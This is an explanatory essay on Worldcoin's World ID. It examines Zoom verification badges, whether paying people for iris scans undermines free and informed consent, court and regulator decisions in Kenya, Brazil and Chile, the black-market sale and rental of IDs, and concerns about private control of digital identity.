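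The badge has little to do with Buterin's one-per-person rule. It shows that the face on the call belongs to a real person whom an Orb has scanned, and it would work just as well if that person had two World IDs. Employees also usually attend work meetings under their own names, so the badge does not take away a pseudonym, and nothing in the process requires them to reveal their other accounts.

Zoom users may not always be able to refuse the scan. Jeff John Roberts, writing in Nusca's Fortune newsletter, reports that companies can decide when to require proof, and may reserve it for sensitive calls. ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation* reports that a host can also hold people in a waiting room until they verify. Because the check uses an Orb image, an employee whose manager required the badge could not use a government document instead, and would have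 to visit an Orb or miss the meeting.

That would be real pressure, but no employer is publicly known to have imposed it so far. The Next Web (2026) warned that companies requiring employees or business partners to verify would take on legal and reputational risks, which may discourage some of them. An employer could also use the badge only for large payments and confirm them by phone for anyone who preferred not to be scanned.

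The same choice could eventually reach bank customers. World's October package for financial firms combines its ID app, the Zoom feature and AgentKit, a tool for dealings that involve AI agents. It is meant for both internal and customer-facing systems, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). At launch World named no bank as a customer, and Torpey notes that its partners were still exploring the technology. Some of those partners, or their crypto arms, had bought World's token, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand.

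## The digital-rights objection: paid consent and private control

In its statement on Worldcoin's launch, EPIC objected to the payments, the risk of misuse or theft, and private control of digital identity. It criticized the payments most harshly, describing them as "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people".

The complaints about payment, including the charge of bribery, and about private control would apply even if the data were perfectly secure. John Davisson's 2022 objection on behalf of EPIC rested on doubts about security, so better cryptography could address much of it.

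### What makes consent free and informed

Consent is informed when people understand what they are agreeing to, and free when nobody has pressured or tricked them into it. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya said that before people give up personal data, they must know what the company is collecting and why, how it will use and share the data, what could go wrong, and that they can change their minds.

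In the summer of 2023, Worldcoin offered the same 25 tokens, worth roughly $50, to people in different circumstances. Hans Trauwitz, a 38-year-old software developer, had his irises scanned at a restaurant in a fashionable part of Mexico City. He admired Altman and hoped the tokens would rise in value, and he told Context, a news site, "I don't think I'm a particularly big target." Another person, waiting for an Orb in Kenya, told the BBC, "I want to register because I'm jobless and ..." as quoted in The Conversation.

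Both Trauwitz and the Kenyan could have refused, but Trauwitz could easily have done without the tokens, while the Kenyan may have needed the money for food or rent. The Conversation's article argues that such offers make privacy a luxury, because poor people may accept future risks to meet immediate needs.

Context spoke to ten people in Mexico City who were unconcerned about their biometrics, and none had read the privacy notice. Agneris Sampieri of the digital-rights group Access Now had read it, and said it did not explain clearly how Worldcoin would use, transfer and store the data. Trauwitz probably consented freely, but may not have been well informed.

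### Whether payment makes a choice unfree

Payment alone doesn't make a choice unfree. Employers pay people to do dangerous work, and most people take jobs because they need money. Someone who refuses the Orb scan is no worse off than before the offer. If payment were banned, the jobless Kenyan would keep her privacy but lose the chance to get the $50.

The groups that sued in Kenya argued that people could not refuse consent without detriment, because they would lose the tokens. This argument is weak because, by the same reasoning, anyone who turned down any offer would be penalized for refusing.

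Sabbat (2025), in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, quotes Miriam Wimmer, a director of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, who argues that money can become a person's only reason for agreeing, so that they give little thought to the risks or even the purpose of the scan. The effect is stronger the more they need the money. This is especially worrying for iris scans because, unlike a worker who can quit a dangerous job, someone who regrets a scan can't get a new iris.

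An awkward consequence of her argument is that paying people more would give them a better deal but also make the offer harder to resist. Lower payments would reduce that pressure, but the company would get the same data for less.

Worldcoin said people received the tokens "simply for being human" and did not describe them as payment for a scan. On this view, the scan only stops people from collecting twice. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin wrote that a practical reason for including such a coin is the easily understood incentive it gives people to learn about the system and sign up.

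Molly White wrote in Citation Needed that Worldcoin had reserved 25 percent of its tokens for insiders, up from an initial 20 percent. She thought the distribution looked more like a venture capital deal than a public good. Most of the supply was still left for others, but the people lining up to be scanned in Kenya were mainly interested in what they could get for their tokens that week.

### How Worldcoin recruited its first users

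In December 2021, Iyus Ruswandi's mother woke him early to join what she described as a technology company's "social assistance giveaway" at an Islamic elementary school. Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, joined a long line of mostly women, some of whom had waited since 6 a.m. Village officials gave out numbered tickets while Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers and scanned irises. He asked a representative what charity this was, but learned nothing new. Guo and Renaldi told his story in MIT Technology Review's April 2022 investigation of Worldcoin's field tests.

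They reported similar visits in two dozen countries, mostly in the developing world. A passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* describes representatives offering cash, AirPods or promises of future wealth, and sometimes paying local officials. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) summarizes findings that many people were rushed or misinformed, that some never received the money they were promised, and that Orb operators often could not answer their questions.

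BuzzFeed News published its own investigation a day earlier. Drawing on internal documents, it reported that the main value of the field test appeared to lie in the Orb and the business of proving that online users are real people. Worldcoin, which had almost half a million iris scans by then, said it would anonymize and delete the biometric data once it had perfected its systems, but gave no date. In 2023, Context asked the company about the test phase and received no response.

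These reports are strong evidence that many early users did not give informed consent. If a villager thinks a charity is handing out aid, his consent isn't informed, whether he receives $50 or nothing. Ruswandi asked why Worldcoin had gone to lower-income communities first rather than crypto enthusiasts. It's a good question, because people who already used cryptocurrency would have understood more of what they were agreeing to.

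The field tests are weaker evidence about people who joined after the launch. Natalia Zuazo, who runs a consulting firm in Argentina, said Worldcoin found more users in poor countries and countries in crisis. Biometric Update pointed out that she had offered no evidence, and that people had also registered in New York, Tokyo and Barcelona. But about half a million Argentines, or 1 percent of the population, had signed up by the spring of 2024, when inflation was around 200 percent and the tokens offered were worth about $70.

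Sabbat gave more specific evidence from Brazil, writing that the company had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying areas with many low-income passers-by, while the media reported that people could earn money from a scan. The company may have had other reasons for choosing those areas, such as cheaper rent, but the choice fits EPIC's charge better than the scenes in Mexico City do.

### What the authorities decided

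In Kenya, five civil-society groups, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, took Worldcoin to court in August 2023. More than 350,000 Kenyans had registered within a week of the launch, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University. The company told the court that participation was voluntary and informed, and denied paying government-issued currency for personal data.

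On May 5, 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled that Worldcoin users' consent was not free, specific or informed. It described the tokens as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". It said tentatively that people "might have felt" they had to agree to get the reward. It was firmer in finding that Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, so those users can hardly be said to have consented to the terms.

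The court ordered the project to erase, under the regulator's supervision, the biometric data it had collected unlawfully. It did not ban iris scanning outright, but it prohibited further collection without a proper risk assessment or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion of the data. Amnesty International Kenya (2025), which had criticized the collection as predatory in 2023, said the judgment showed that companies could not turn Kenyans' personal data into a commodity.

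In January 2025 Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop offering compensation for iris scans because payment "may interfere with the free expression of will", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025). Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, welcomed the order. The company, which said it complied with Brazilian law, appealed, but the ban took effect in February after the ANPD's board rejected the appeal.

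Sabbat states explicitly in the vote that the agency had stopped only Worldcoin's payments for scans in Brazil. The company was still free to scan anyone willing to do it without payment. Privacy Guides wrongly describes this as a ban on Worldcoin in the country.

In May 2025 the company proposed a referral program instead. Maria would receive nothing for her own scan, but 24 hours later she could start inviting friends and earn tokens for each one who got scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order because it separated the scan from the reward. Sabbat disagreed, and the board sided with him in August. He argued that the change was only one of form, because the company would still pay only when somebody handed over biometric data.

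He seems to be right, though the staff had a point. Maria would still have to be scanned before she could earn anything. But she would also have to persuade someone else before she got any money, which is less tempting to a person who needs cash today. The decision was also precautionary. The board found that the company had not shown its plan removed the risk, and left a full judgment of the business to the continuing investigation.

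In July 2026, São Paulo's public prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and an Amazon subsidiary, asking the court to halt paid iris collection, as Albuquerque (2026) reported in *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*. According to Gonçalves (2026), in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*, the prosecutors say that more than 400,000 people in the city received 300 to 700 reais for a scan. They are seeking 240 million reais, or about 600 reais per person. Tools for Humanity denies wrongdoing.

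Not every challenge has succeeded. In Chile, Moisés Sánchez had his irises scanned at a shopping mall in March 2024 and later went to court, complaining that the terms' objectives were unclear. A court in Valparaíso refused to hear the case, saying the facts he described could not amount to a violation of his constitutional rights.

### Selling and renting an ID

Payment also creates a problem for websites that rely on World ID. Buterin explained in 2023 that a person can register someone else's key for cash. Suppose Samuel needs money and a buyer offers him $30. As in a forced registration, he holds up a QR code during his scan, this time containing the buyer's key, and the buyer gets a World ID that passed every check.

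Samuel never had the private key, so he can't use the ID. A buyer who gets IDs this way from a thousand people gets a thousand votes in an online poll. The Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity teams told Buterin that neither was seeing many deepfake attacks, because hiring low-wage workers to sign up was so cheap and easy.

White reported that a black market had already appeared in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere, and that many of the buyers were in China, where Worldcoin was restricted. Worldcoin said it had upgraded its security in response to such sales and to the theft of operators' login credentials, according to Fortune (2023).

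Re-registration, Buterin's remedy for forced sign-ups, also helps here, because the buyer can't count on keeping an ID that Samuel can cancel. Samuel has a financial reason to cancel it, since he would then receive the remaining weekly tokens himself. At the time of White's essay, a user could claim one token a week, worth about $2.35, or about $122 a year. If Samuel canceled the ID after two weeks, the buyer would get less than $5 of that.

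This works only if Samuel knows he can re-register and has an Orb nearby. White calculated that there was only one Orb for every 23 million people. The buyer might also threaten to hurt him if the ID stops working. The sign-up grant of 25 tokens was worth about $59, so a buyer who could claim and sell it immediately would profit from a $30 purchase even if Samuel canceled the ID the next day.

Renting an ID is harder to stop. Suppose Samuel registers his own key, and someone pays him $5 to vote a certain way in an online poll. He has no reason to cancel his ID afterwards, because he still wants to use it, and canceling it would not necessarily undo the vote. Buterin thought renting was harmless for a basic income, since a day's income would rent for what it was worth, but he called it a huge problem for voting.

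One partial answer is a voting system called MACI, which lets Samuel secretly replace his vote, so the buyer can't tell whether the vote he paid for counted. This does not help if the buyer controlled the key from the start, as in the sale above. Buterin suggested having four randomly chosen local people take part in each registration to prevent a buyer from interfering. He also suggested running whole applications inside a multi-party computation, so that users could not prove to a buyer what they had done.

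World's newer face checks should help prevent sales, because a buyer's selfie would not match the Orb's picture of Samuel. But they would do little to prevent renting, since Samuel could pass the check himself and then vote as instructed.

### Private control

White wrote that Altman was selling "the antidote to the poison" that he also sells, which is much the same complaint as Elizabeth Renieris's.

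This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Worldcoin's system fails or that nobody needs it. Other companies also make capable chatbots, so websites would still have a bot problem if OpenAI closed. Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME for *The Orb Will See You Now* (2025) that the internet will inevitably need some kind of proof of humanity. She thought the real question was whether it would be centralized or protect privacy.

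White's argument about choice is more troubling. The investor Kyle Samani had answered critics by saying that anyone who didn't want a scan could skip it. White accepted this for trivial uses, such as giveaways of digital collectibles, but Worldcoin also hoped to support "global democratic processes". She pointed to Aadhaar, India's biometric ID, which was officially optional, but some HIV patients had to provide their Aadhaar number to get treatment.

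World is not close to that position. But *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools that could bring it into banking, which people can't easily avoid. If a bank required an Orb scan, its customers would find it harder to refuse than to ignore an Orb in a mall.

EPIC's demand for democratic agreement is harder to test, because few technology companies ask the public for permission before they launch. Obeying regulators is a lower standard, and Worldcoin did poorly by it in Kenya. The Kenyan regulator told the company in May 2023 to stop collecting sensitive data immediately, according to its account in the court judgment. The company replied in June that it had a lawful basis, and went ahead with its public launch in July. The company was entitled to dispute the regulator's reading of the law, but it kept scanning people in the meantime.

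Altman and Blania answered their critics at a privacy conference in 2025. Altman said that people need time to get comfortable with new technology, and that some had come to see World as "a new approach to privacy", according to IAPP (2025). Blania pointed to the project's use of zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation. He urged technology leaders to work closely with regulators and wanted regulators to employ more engineers.

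Their answer is fairly good on privacy, where the design had improved, but much weaker on payment and control. Poor people would need the money just as urgently once they were familiar with the Orb, and engineers at a data protection agency could check the cryptography without giving the public a say in who runs the system. Blania also said that the technology "only really matters" if many people use it. But the more websites and banks rely on World ID, the harder it will be to follow Samani's advice and skip the scan.
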